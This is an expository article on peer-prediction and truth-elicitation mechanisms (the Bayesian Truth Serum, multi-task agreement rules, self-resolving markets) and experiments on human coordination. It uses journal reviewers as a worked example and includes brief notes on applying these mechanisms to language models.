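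This still leaves two equilibria that pay more than honesty. Reviewers earn 1 each if they all always say "flawed", and 0.40 each if they all always say "sound". So the journal fines a reviewer whenever all the *other* reviewers give the same answer. Her own answer can't affect whether she is fined, so the fine doesn't change what she should say, but it does change which equilibrium pays most. With 40 reviewers and a fine of 1, honest reviewers earn 0.36 on average, while those who always say "flawed" earn nothing and those who always say "sound" lose 0.60.

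The number of reviewers matters because honest panels are sometimes unanimous too. With 40 reviewers, that happens so rarely that the fine costs an honest reviewer about 0.01 on average. Under Kong and colleagues' condition, about 30 reviewers per paper would be enough here, and they get a similar number for their own example. They say that no payment rule can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium with only two respondents. The journal must still know the respondents' shared beliefs, and the two answers must not be equally likely in advance. A journal that sends each paper to two or three people can't meet these conditions, but a website with hundreds of ratings per restaurant might.

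### Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT found a way to manage without knowing what the respondents believe. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), he had each respondent give two things: her own answer, and her prediction of the share of people who will give each answer. A respondent who answers *k* scores

log(*x̄*ₖ / *ȳ*ₖ) + *α* Σ *x̄*ⱼ log(*y*ⱼ / *x̄*ⱼ)

where *x̄*ⱼ is the share of people who actually answer *j*, *y*ⱼ is the share she predicted, and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer. The number *α* is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. The second term rewards good predictions. It is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

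The first term rewards an answer for being "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. A diner who disliked a restaurant will expect more complaints than a diner who enjoyed it. She will therefore think that the others, on average, underestimate the number of complaints, and she will expect "bad" to be surprisingly common.

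Here is how the first term works out for a very large panel of honest reviewers:

| | Good paper | Bad paper |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "flawed" | 10% | 70% |
| Share predicted by those who saw "sound" | 15% | 15% |
| Share predicted by those who saw "flawed" | 48% | 48% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions | 16% | 34% |
| Score for saying "flawed" | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Score for saying "sound" | 0.10 | −0.70 |

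A reviewer who sees a flaw thinks there is a 64% chance that the paper is bad. She earns 0.28 on average by saying "flawed" and loses 0.41 by saying "sound". A reviewer who sees no flaw earns 0.04 on average by saying "sound" and loses 0.40 by saying "flawed". The organiser doesn't need to know that 80% of papers are good, because the predictions supply this information.

Respondents still need a common prior, meaning they would all have the same beliefs if they had seen the same evidence. There also have to be many of them. Prelec's main proof assumes an infinite population, so that no single answer affects the shares. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models, Prelec also gave a formula for groups as small as three. Later researchers made the method work for small groups under fewer assumptions, at first only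 for yes/no questions.

If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone will, nobody's answer is surprising and each respondent earns 0. Honest reviewers average 0.095 × (1 − *α*), so honesty pays better than conformity when *α* is below 1. At *α* = 1 the payments always add up to zero, so no equilibrium pays the group more than any other. In general, Prelec proved only that the truthful equilibrium pays at least as much in total as any other equilibrium.

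But that proof covers only equilibria, and a group with a binding agreement can earn more. If all the reviewers say "sound" but predict that only 85% of them will, each earns 0.16 × (1 − *α*), well above the honest average. This isn't an equilibrium, because each reviewer could earn more by correcting her own prediction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* describes a similar case, in which a group of model answers had converged on one option but the predictions had not, so the score was high when it should have been zero.

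Prelec identified two situations, noted in the same work, in which the advantage of honesty shrinks towards nothing. One is when everyone already knows what share of people gives each answer. If everybody has read that 30% of drivers text at the wheel, a driver learns little about others from her own habits, and no answer can be very surprising. The other is when people give the same answer for different reasons. MIT's page on the research programme, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts among its applications.

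### The surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can use the same two questions to choose an answer as well as to set payments. The method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is large and famous, so most people say yes and expect nearly everybody to agree. Those who know about Harrisburg say no, and many of them expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60% say yes and predict that 10% of people will say no, while 40% say no and predict that 25% will. "No" wins because its actual share, 40%, is higher than the average prediction of 16%.

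On a yes/no question, each respondent is unsure which answer is right, so her prediction of the "no" vote falls between the share she would expect if the answer were yes and the share she would expect if it were no. More people vote no when no is right, so in that case the actual "no" vote is higher than anyone predicted.

Choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted also works for reviewers. If only 40% of reviewers called bad papers flawed, and 10% called good papers flawed, a large panel would pass every bad paper by majority vote. But every honest prediction of the "flawed" share would lie between 10% and 40%, so the actual 40% on a bad paper would exceed all of them.

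This depends on people knowing how the vote would go in each case. If the few who have heard of Harrisburg assume that everyone else has too, they will predict a large "no" vote, and "no" may not be surprisingly popular. The method also can't recover a fact that nobody in the group knows.

### Comparing answers across several tasks

Collecting predictions is extra work. An organiser with a batch of similar questions doesn't need predictions or any knowledge of the respondents' beliefs, because the organiser can use answers to other questions to estimate how often two people would agree by chance.

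Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this idea for yes/no questions in *Crowdsourced judgement elicitation with endogenous proficiency* (2013). Two reviewers both judge one paper, and each also judges another paper that the first comparison doesn't use. The payment is

[1 if their answers on the shared paper match] − [1 if their answers on the two different papers match]

with 0 in place of 1 where the answers differ. Honest reviewers agree about the same paper 77.2% of the time. On two different papers they agree 65.7% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²), since most papers seem sound to everyone. The difference is 0.115. Reviewers who always say "sound" agree 100% of the time on both, so they earn 0.

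A reviewer who sees a flaw now has a reason to report it. If she says "flawed", she matches her honest colleague 48% of the time on the same paper and only 22% of the time on a different one, so she gains 0.26. If she says "sound", she matches 52% of the time on the same paper but 78% on a different one, so she loses 0.26. Rare answers match by chance less often, so the second part of the payment subtracts less when she gives one.

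With more than two possible answers, exact matching is too crude. A referee who says "minor revisions" has partly agreed with one who says "accept". Shnayder and colleagues dealt with this in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes their rule, called Correlated Agreement, as one built on a table of differences:

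Δ(*a*, *b*) = Pr(she sees *a* and he sees *b*) − Pr(she sees *a*) × Pr(he sees *b*)

The organiser counts two answers as agreeing whenever Δ is positive, that is, when the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. Under this rule, no strategy earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the evidence earns strictly less. The rule loses some detail, because if "accept" and "minor revisions" count as agreeing with the same set of answers, a referee earns just as much by saying one when she means the other.

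These rules need a batch of questions that look alike before anyone studies them, and they assume that a respondent treats every question the same way. They are therefore much better suited to image labels or student essays than to a single question about the next pandemic.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that these rules are versions of one idea, which is to pay each respondent for the mutual information between her answers and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In Shannon's standard version, it is the sum over all pairs of answers of

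Pr(*a*, *b*) × log₂[Pr(*a*, *b*) / (Pr(*a*) × Pr(*b*))]

Two honest reviewers' reports share 0.07 bits of information per paper. If one reviewer always says "sound", the reports share none. If she instead reports a random half of the flaws she sees, they share 0.03 bits.

This is an example of the data processing inequality, the theorem that altering one thing without further evidence cannot increase the information it carries about another. A respondent who has only her signal can report it, blur it or discard it, and only blurring or discarding it can lower her expected payment. Since this holds whatever strategy her peer uses, honesty is a dominant strategy, which is a stronger property than being an equilibrium. The 0.115 from the multi-task rule is also a measure of this kind, equal to half the total gap between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur by chance.

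Measuring mutual information takes a great many questions, and Kong and Schoenebeck assumed an unlimited supply. Kong later found a rule that needs very few. For yes/no questions, such as whether a paper is flawed, the journal gives two reviewers the same four papers and splits the papers into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if both reviewers call the same paper flawed and the other sound, −1 if they call opposite papers flawed, and 0 if either reviewer gives both papers the same verdict. The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. A reviewer who gives every paper the same verdict always earns 0, while honest reviewers average only about 0.013, so the journal would have to multiply the payments by a large number.

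*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that four tasks is the minimum for questions with two possible answers. With *n* possible answers, a rule with nontrivial payments needs at least 2*n* tasks to keep honesty optimal against every strategy applied task by task. A five-star rating system therefore needs at least ten shared items. If one respondent has more possible answers than the other, no such rule with a fixed number of tasks can keep honesty optimal for both.

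Real reviewers may not treat each task separately. A reviewer who thinks a journal expects her to reject a quarter of submissions might look over the whole batch before deciding which to call flawed. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) analyses Kong's rule when a person's answer to one question can depend on everything she saw in the others.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model forecasts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the participant whose answer it saw is paid according to how much the forecast improves. These forecasts replace the prior that the organiser had to know in Miller and colleagues' method. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more.

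*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) evaluates a worker without peers by comparing her repeated answers to the same task with her answers to new tasks. This would be hard to do with people, who remember their earlier answers. It also measures consistency, and a worker can be consistently wrong. According to the paper, the information that repeated answers share may not equal the information they contain about the task.

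### Respondents who want a prize

All the guarantees so far concern average scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) argues that people often care about something else. For example, students who mark each other's work might want an A more than extra points. Honesty may then stop being an equilibrium.

Under the rule of Miller and colleagues, a prize for high scores can reward reviewers for misreporting what they saw. Suppose the journal gives a prize to any reviewer who scores above 0.6. A reviewer who sees a flaw and reports it will score 0.54 or 0.46, so she can't win. If she says "sound" instead, she scores 0.96 whenever her colleague also says "sound", which gives her a 52% chance of the prize.

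The 2025 work proposes rules under which honesty is stochastically dominant, meaning that an honest respondent is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. A respondent should then be honest whatever the points are worth to her, as long as she prefers more to fewer. An organiser can get a similar result by using the score as a respondent's chance of winning one fixed prize, although luck then plays a larger part in who gets paid.

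Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extends this to rankings. Two people rank the same items, and each earns more for every pair of items that both put in the same order. Under several standard models of how rankings vary, honesty is stochastically dominant when the peer is honest. The rule is close to a plain payment for agreement, and it works because, in those models, a person's own ranking is her best guess at her peer's. A reviewer who spots a rare flaw can't assume that about her own opinion. Yu also proves that honesty pays more than other shared strategies that don't depend on how the items are listed. The proof doesn't cover people who all rank types of sushi alphabetically, even though they would agree perfectly.

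### Markets that resolve themselves

The rules so far collect answers without combining them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does both for a single question, and they score each participant against a later one who knows more. It runs as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has a private signal, and states a probability.
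2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last few participants, *k* of them, receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns a score for how far she moved the forecast towards the final one.

If the final forecast gives yes a probability *r*, and a participant moved the forecast from *p* to *q*, she earns

*r* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

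Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. A participant who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

Because the final participant has seen her forecast, she may be tempted to exaggerate. Two matching forecasts of 90% get a better raw score than two of 60%, so she would like to push the final participant towards certainty. Hiding her forecast from him doesn't solve the problem, since she would then shade it towards what everyone knew at the start, as respondents do in ordinary Schelling games. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both temptations fade as the final participant gains evidence that she lacks. They prove that the gap between her own probability and her expectation of his is at most

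¼ × [(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)] × (1 − *δ*)*ᵏ*

where *η* is the smallest probability of any signal and *δ* measures how informative each signal is at the least. Each extra signal shrinks the limit by the same proportion. If the participants were reviewers like those in the example, *η* would be 0.1 and 1 − *δ* would be 0.78, so it would take 23 later reviewers to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. When *k* is large enough, honesty is strictly the best choice for anyone who expects the others to be honest.

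That number is hard to meet for a question that needs a week of modelling, and the journal would pay all 23 a flat fee, which gives them no reason to work. The proof also requires participants to share a prior, reason perfectly, and have signals that are independent given the truth. Forecasters who have all read the same book don't meet the last condition.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls this the clearest approach its author has seen to a closely related problem, but raises a concern about the last trader's power. If participants come from two camps with different priors, a last trader from one camp may dismiss the other camp's forecasts as inconsistent with his own view of the world. Everyone's pay then depends on which camp the last trader belongs to. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which reduces the role of luck but would still favour the larger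 camp.

Lehmann is more sceptical. He sees no reason apart from the equilibrium proof to expect such a market to work, since what people trade in it has no fundamental value, as in a bubble. He also discusses a conventional market on whether studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the researchers paid out on the final prices, and no participant objected. But the traders had expected to be paid on real outcomes, so their success is not evidence of how they would have behaved without that expectation. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise call empirical tests the most important next step.

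### Swapped labels and irrelevant cues

In a self-resolving market, people who all repeat one forecast earn nothing, but they could still swap the meanings of yes and no. If every reviewer in a multi-task scheme calls sound papers "flawed" and flawed ones "sound", their answers match as often as before and they earn the same 0.115.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the organiser doesn't know the respondents' prior, no payment rule can guarantee that honesty pays more than everyone swapping the labels, such as calling sound papers flawed and flawed papers sound. Consider two journals that are mirror images, one where 78% of papers look sound and one where 78% look flawed. Reviewers who swap the labels at the first journal send in the same answers as honest reviewers at the second,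 and vice versa. An organiser who can't tell the journals apart must pay the same for the same answers, so if honesty paid more than swapping at the first journal, swapping would pay more than honesty at the second.

They instead offer a rule under which honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone swaps the labels, which pays the same. The rule rewards each respondent for agreement and the group as a whole for disagreement, so people who collude to agree reduce what they all earn. An organiser who knows the prior can do better, which is why Kong and colleagues required the two answers to have different probabilities. Label swapping is not much of a threat in practice, because it would take remarkable coordination to get referees to call good papers bad.

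Reviewers could much more plausibly agree on an irrelevant cue. The proofs assume that a respondent sees only her own signal, but real reviewers can all see the length of the paper, the fame of the university and whether the title contains a question mark. Suppose half of all papers are long, and everyone says "sound" for long papers and "flawed" for short ones without reading them. Reviewers then agree every time on the same paper and half the time on two different papers. The multi-task rule pays them 0.5 each, more than four times what honest reviewers earn. The mutual information between their reports is a full bit per paper, compared with 0.07 for honest reviewers.

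## What do people do when they are paid to match each other?

The theory shows which patterns of answers are stable and what each one pays, but it can't predict which one people will choose. In experiments, people change their answers when an organiser pays them for matching. In the first controlled online test of a peer prediction rule, hardly any group settled on answering honestly. Surveys that used Bayesian Truth Serum had better results, though it is less clear that the payment rule caused the improvement.

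### Picking an answer and matching one

Schelling's puzzles had no comparison group, so some people may have chosen heads just because they liked it. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) addressed this by asking the same questions of people who only had to pick an answer and people who had a reason to match a partner. If the two groups answer differently, the wish to match is probably the cause.

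Someone asked to name any number might give a favourite, but someone trying to match a stranger does better to look for a rule the stranger might also use, such as "take the first one", which leads to 1. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2012) reports that Mehta and colleagues found picking and matching led to different answers, as Schelling had expected, but only in relatively few of the tasks. Even in those tasks, the people trying to match might just have misjudged what others like.

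A later experiment, which Bardsley and Ule also describe, tested that possibility by adding a third group that guessed what someone in the picking group had chosen. One question offered four makes of car: Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar.

| Task | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Pick one | Jaguar |
| Guess what a picker chose | Ferrari |
| Match a partner | Ford |

People trying to match chose Ford, rather than the car that pickers liked best or the one that guessers expected pickers to like, probably because Ford is the only ordinary brand on the list. Two people who both decide on "the ordinary one" always match, while two who decide on "a luxury car" still have three to choose from and will match only a third of the time.

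In another question the options were 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 8, and each number was also the prize for matching on it. Pickers and guessers mostly chose a 10. Among people trying to match, the most common choice was the 8. This makes sense if nobody can tell the three 10s apart, because a one-in-three chance of 10 is worth about 3.3 on average, and the 8 is certain if both partners see that it is unique. (Only one of the study's two experiments gave strong support to this account.)

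These results show that people trying to match will set aside both their own preference and their best guess at other people's preferences if a third answer is easier to agree on. None of the questions had a true answer, so the results can't show whether people would also give up the truth to match.

Bardsley and Ule also ran their own experiment with 44 people in Amsterdam. Each person named a whole number from 1 to 10. If both partners named the same number, each won that amount, and if not, each lost the larger of the two numbers. Naming 10 is therefore the riskiest choice, but it pays best if both partners make it. When both partners could choose freely, 66% named 10. When a computer chose at random for the partner, the most common choice was 1. Many people will therefore take a risk to reach the best outcome for the pair, provided they think their partner can see it too. This is a problem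 for an organiser whose payment rule makes an uninformative equilibrium pay more than honesty.

### How often people match

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, repeated the comparison between picking and matching and added a group paid to give different answers. They asked open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and measured the agreement rate, the probability that two people answering separately give the same answer. The rate rose when people were paid to match and fell when they were paid to differ.

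Even the people trying to match gave the same answer only 31% of the time, averaged over the questions. That is about the rate you would get if 56% of people gave one answer and no two of the others gave the same answer (0.56² is 0.31). This lends some support to Buterin's argument that respondents who can't talk to each other will struggle to settle on the same lie when many answers are possible.

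The same experiment tested 16 language models, each playing against a separate copy of itself. The copies agreed 72% of the time when rewarded for matching, much more often than people did. They also agreed 27% of the time when rewarded for differing, compared with 3.5% for people. Every model repeated itself more than people did when there was no reason to match or differ. Pairs of different models agreed less often, but the same gaps between models and people remained. An organiser who uses copies of one model as respondents should therefore expect much agreement that has nothing to do with the question.

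### Labelling images

The ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in 2004, applied matching to questions that have right answers. Generic words, such as "bird" for a woodcock, did well because players could match on them most quickly.

Von Ahn and Dabbish responded with "taboo words". Once players had agreed on a word for an image, such as "bird", the game could bar later pairs from using it for that image. Those pairs had to find other words, so the image gradually collected more labels. But the ban only moves players on to the next most obvious word, which may be "brown" rather than "woodcock".

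Jain and Parkes later analysed the game mathematically. In their model, when players care only about matching quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first. Players who prefer to match on rarer words can have a reason to think harder. The labels were still often accurate, because common words such as "bird" are usually true of the picture, though not very informative.

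### Trick or treat

The ESP game couldn't show whether players were hiding what they knew, because nobody recorded what they knew. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues solved this by supplying each player's signal themselves. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them a Halloween story.

Some children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives one sweet. At a type A house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and at a type B house 70% are M&M's. A clown then asks each child which sweet she got and pays her based on her claim and the other children's. The instructions made clear that a child could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check.

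After passing a quiz on the rules, 1,988 workers each played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each worker earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring an unseen strategy from a sequence of visible actions, to estimate when each player was being honest. A simpler method gave almost identical results.

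Under the first payment rule, the clown compared each claim with that of one randomly chosen peer and paid in dollars as follows:

| | Peer says "M&M's" | Peer says "gummy bears" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player says "M&M's"** | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| **Player says "gummy bears"** | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here. A player holding gummy bears who expects the others to be honest earns $0.90 on average by telling the truth and $0.57 by lying. But if everyone always says "M&M's", each player earns $1.50 every time, while players in honest groups average $0.91.

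Under the second rule, players earned $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise. Gao and colleagues hoped that paying the same for both fixed answers would make it harder for players to settle on one.

The other two rules used groups of four and punished unanimity, much like the fines described in the last section. Under the third, players earned $1.50 for being in a majority of three, $0.90 for being the odd one out, $0.80 if all four agreed and $0.10 if the group split evenly. Any member of a unanimous group could therefore gain by switching. The fourth rule paid only $0.15 each to a unanimous group, against an average of $0.50 for honest players. The results by the end of the games were as follows:

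| Payment rule | Games | Settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Settled on honesty | Average if all honest | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay more | 103 | about 46% (all "M&M's") | 5% or fewer | $0.91 | $1.13 |
| 2. Any match pays the same | 104 | 36% (all "gummy bears") | under 4% | $0.98 | $1.05 |
| 3. Unanimity unstable | 103 | under 5% (three against one) | none | $0.90 | $0.87 |
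| 4. Unanimity pays little | 103 | under 2% (all "M&M's") | none | $0.50 | $0.57 |

### How honesty broke down

Under the first rule, a third of the players said "M&M's" in every round, and another third switched to it during the game. The payments help explain why so many switched. Suppose one of a player's two peers always says "M&M's" and the other is honest. If she holds gummy bears, there is a 67% chance that the peer she has to match will say "M&M's", so she earns about $1.04 on average by lying and $0.60 by telling the truth. One player who always says "M&M's" is therefore enough to make honesty less profitable for the other two. If the third who always said "M&M's" were spread randomly across groups, about 70% of the groups had at least one of them.

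More players started out honest under the second rule (32%) than under the first (16%). But gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets overall, and nearly all the honest players who changed strategy switched to always saying "gummy bears". In the exit survey, players said they did this deliberately after noticing that others were more likely to receive gummy bears. The reviewers in the earlier example had the same reason to call every paper sound, except that a much larger share of papers had to look sound. Although honesty was an equilibrium in this game, a small imbalance in the sweets still gave players an answer to coordinate on.

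Rules 3 and 4 stopped players from settling on one fixed answer, but didn't get them to answer honestly instead. Under rule 3, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what else to do. In about 11% of games, the whole group appeared to be playing an equilibrium in which everyone answers at random, which also gives the clown no information.

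The fourth rule also gave players holding gummy bears little reason to be honest. When three of the four players said "M&M's", those three earned $1.50 each, but three who said "gummy bears" earned only $0.90 each. A player holding gummy bears who expected the other three to be honest would earn about $0.39 by telling the truth and $0.37 by lying. By the end, 26% of players were always saying "M&M's". This rule is therefore a poor test of whether people tell the truth when honesty clearly pays best. The third rule is a better test, since the same player would earn about 17 cents more by being honest, and no group settled on the truth under that rule either.

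### Flat pay did better

Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds of them reported every sweet honestly, compared with about 15% to 20% of players under the first, third and fourth payment rules.

These individual figures are fairer to peer prediction than the group figures, because a group counts as honest only if every member is. If two-thirds of people were honest, independently of each other, only 30% of groups of three and 20% of groups of four would count as honest. The gap between the individual figures is still very large.

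It is harder to say how much of that gap comes from the payment rule. The people on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Someone who watches two strangers say "M&M's" ten times in a row may start to copy them under any payment rule. A group on flat pay who could see each other's claims would have helped separate the two effects.

Playing repeatedly with the same partners also makes it easier to settle on a fixed answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated game can have equilibria that a single round doesn't, and suggest reshuffling the groups after every round. They chose repeated play because they expected people to use such systems that way. Reviewers and jurors who answer many similar questions do get this practice, but a respondent who answers one question about a pandemic doesn't.

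The most important limitation is that honesty took no effort, because the player only had to click on the sweet shown on the screen. Gao and colleagues think this is why flat pay did so well. Telling the truth was easier than inventing a strategy, and seeing the payment tables led people to look for one. They suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where finding the truth is much harder than gaming the payments. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A reviewer who has to spend a day on a paper may need some reward for reading it, but the same reward gives her a reason to look for a way to match other reviewers without reading it.

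Kong and colleagues raise a different objection, that the players knew only the payoffs and weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium. A real organiser would want to tell them. Doing so might well have helped under the third rule, but it would have been a little awkward under the first two, because a group that ignored the advice could earn more. In the first version the difference was 59 cents a round.

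### Surveys with Bayesian Truth Serum

Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores a respondent's own answer together with her forecast of everyone else's, has a better record. In an anonymous survey published in 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. According to Gao and colleagues, a higher share admitted to such practices in the truth serum group than in the control group.

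Weaver and Prelec (2013) used questions whose honest answers were easier to judge. They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and a third of the items didn't exist. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people in control groups, even when they also had a reason to exaggerate. Frank and colleagues (2017) ran much larger online surveys, using questions for which they knew roughly how honest answers would be distributed. They too found that the truth serum made answers more honest.

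These results seem to contradict those of the Halloween game, where players had a table of four or eight payments and could easily see that always saying "M&M's" might pay. But few survey respondents could work out a profitable lie from a formula full of logarithms, and they had no running summary of other people's answers to copy. People who can't see how to game a payment may tell the truth instead.

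Respondents may also have believed what the organisers told them. John and colleagues told psychologists in the truth-serum group that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation to charity. That statement alone might raise admissions, whatever formula determines the donation. If so, the method depends on respondents believing the organiser, and it could stop working once they learn enough about the formula to coordinate.

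One of Weaver and Prelec's findings counts against this explanation. People who were paid based on their scores, with no explanation of the method, became less likely to claim to recognise invented items as the survey went on. They seem to have learned from the payments themselves. This is the best evidence that the rule can work without a promise attached. However, they learned to stop claiming knowledge they didn't have, and it is hard to say whether they would have learned to volunteer an unpopular opinion.

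### Agreement, honesty and accuracy

Another reason the studies disagree is that they measured different things. Mehta and colleagues and Ballestero and colleagues measured agreement on questions with no right answer. The Halloween game measured honesty about a signal the experimenters had handed out. Weaver and Prelec could tell that a claim to recognise an invented brand was false, whereas Frank and colleagues could judge honesty only for a whole group. In the survey of psychologists, nobody knew the true rate of misconduct, so we can treat more admissions as more honesty only if we assume, reasonably, that people hide misconduct more often than they invent it.

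None of these experiments asked people to research a hard question and then compared their answers with the truth. How much honest answers reveal about the truth depends on how good the respondents' signals are. In the Halloween game, a clown who wanted to know the type of house could ask three honest children and go with the sweet that most of them named. He would be right 84% of the time, though all three would agree in only 45% of rounds. If the children always said "M&M's", they would agree in every round, but the clown would do no better than a coin toss.

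## Does adding an expert keep the answers tied to the truth?

An organiser who can't stop respondents from agreeing on a convenient answer could add someone who won't go along with it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested this in 2021 for contests that reward the team closest to the average guess. He thought the organiser could probably stop teams from settling on a round number by hiring one expert to make an educated guess outside the contest and adding it to the teams' guesses.

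In theory this works. Suppose ten teams write 1,000 and the expert writes 100. The average is 918, so a team that had written 950 would have beaten the others. Whatever number the teams all choose, one of them could do better by moving slightly toward the expert's number, unless they are already there. But a team that takes one step of this reasoning writes 918, and after eight steps it is only just past halfway to 100. The teams also have to predict what the expert will say, either by working on the question or by guessing what experts usually say.

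### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues give a more formal argument with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who can answer 0, 100 million or 500 million and win a prize only if they all match. Because Anna always does the serious modelling, the other two can't win with a lazy answer. The argument makes five assumptions:

1. At least one forecaster works hard whatever the others do.
2. The others know that such a person is taking part, though they needn't know who it is.
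3. The prize is large enough to make the work worthwhile.
4. Everyone who does the work expects everyone else who does it to reach the same figure.
5. A single mismatch costs everybody the prize.

People who work hard on the pandemic question would probably not all reach the same figure, since two careful models of the next century could easily differ by a factor of ten. The all-or-nothing prize matters just as much, because it lets Anna veto every lazy answer.

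Karger and colleagues say the argument also holds for 10, 100 or a million forecasters. But hard work is less likely to be worthwhile in a large group. Suppose there are 100 forecasters, Anna is certain to do the modelling, and each of the others has a 90% chance of doing it. If Bob does the modelling, the chance that all the others have too is 0.9^98, or about one in 30,000. He would need an enormous prize to justify a week of work.

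### A lone expert and the median

Karger and colleagues propose a gentler payment for actual use. The organiser divides the forecasters into two independent teams and pays each forecaster more the smaller the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. Anna no longer has a veto under this rule. Suppose the other team has twelve members, and those who do the modelling answer 500 million while the rest answer 0:

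| Members who do the modelling | Team's median | Team's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 million |
| 5 | 0 | 208 million |
| 6 | 250 million | 250 million |
| 7 | 500 million | 292 million |

If eleven members write 0 and one expert writes 500 million, the median is still 0. A forecaster who expects this should also write 0, however much modelling she has done. The expert has no effect on anyone's payment until about half of his teammates give the same answer he does.

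Karger and colleagues chose the median so that a few outliers couldn't distort the result. A lone expert on a lazy team is also an outlier, so the median limits the expert's influence too. Averaging would let the expert's answer shift the result, but a crank's answer could shift it just as much.

In practice, the proposal is to fill both teams with forecasters who have strong records and care about their reputations, rather than rely on a single expert like Anna. Each member would have to contribute visibly to the team's discussions, and outside judges could score members' explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. These measures might well produce the majority of hard workers that the median needs. But then the accuracy of the answers would depend mostly on recruitment and supervision, not on the one known expert in the original argument.

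They also offer a second model, without Anna. Every forecaster cares at least a little about being right, as well as about the prize for matching the others, and each does best by reporting her own evidence. But these forecasters have no public information, and public information is what makes private evidence lose weight in Morris and Shin's model.

### How often the expert must be the benchmark

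An organiser could instead keep the simple payment for matching and sometimes compare a respondent with an expert instead of a peer. If the organiser picked one benchmark at random from eleven ordinary respondents and an expert, the expert would be the benchmark 8% of the time. The reviewer example gives a sense of whether that is enough. (The thresholds below are original calculations from that example, not published results.)

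A reviewer who sees a flaw thinks there is a 64% chance that the paper is bad, but only a 48% chance that an honest colleague saw a flaw too. Suppose that with probability *e* the journal compares her verdict with that of an expert who is always right, and otherwise with her colleague's. She is paid 1 if the two verdicts match, and she doesn't know in advance which comparison the journal will make.

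1. Against the expert, "flawed" matches 64% of the time and "sound" 36%, so honesty gains her 0.273 on average.
2. Against an honest colleague, "flawed" matches 48% of the time and "sound" 52%, so honesty costs her 0.036.
3. With honest colleagues, she should therefore report the flaw if 0.273*e* is at least 0.036(1 − *e*), which means that *e* must be at least 12%.
4. If her colleagues always say "sound", honesty costs her the whole payment whenever the journal uses one of them. She should then report the flaw only if 0.273*e* is at least 1 − *e*, which means that *e* must be at least 79%.

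An expert who is right 90% of the time, whether the paper is good or bad, has to be the benchmark slightly more often:

| | Expert always right | Expert right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues are honest | 12% | 14% |
| Colleagues always say "sound" | 79% | 82% |

The expert's accuracy matters much less here than what the other reviewers do. When the expert is the benchmark between 12% and 79% of the time, honesty is an equilibrium, and so is calling every paper sound. An expert can therefore keep an honest panel honest fairly easily, but can hardly make a panel honest once it has settled on one answer. Even a reviewer certain that a paper was bad would go along with such a panel unless the expert was the benchmark at least half the time. A journal with a limited budget for experts might do best to use them heavily at the start, before reviewers settle on "sound".

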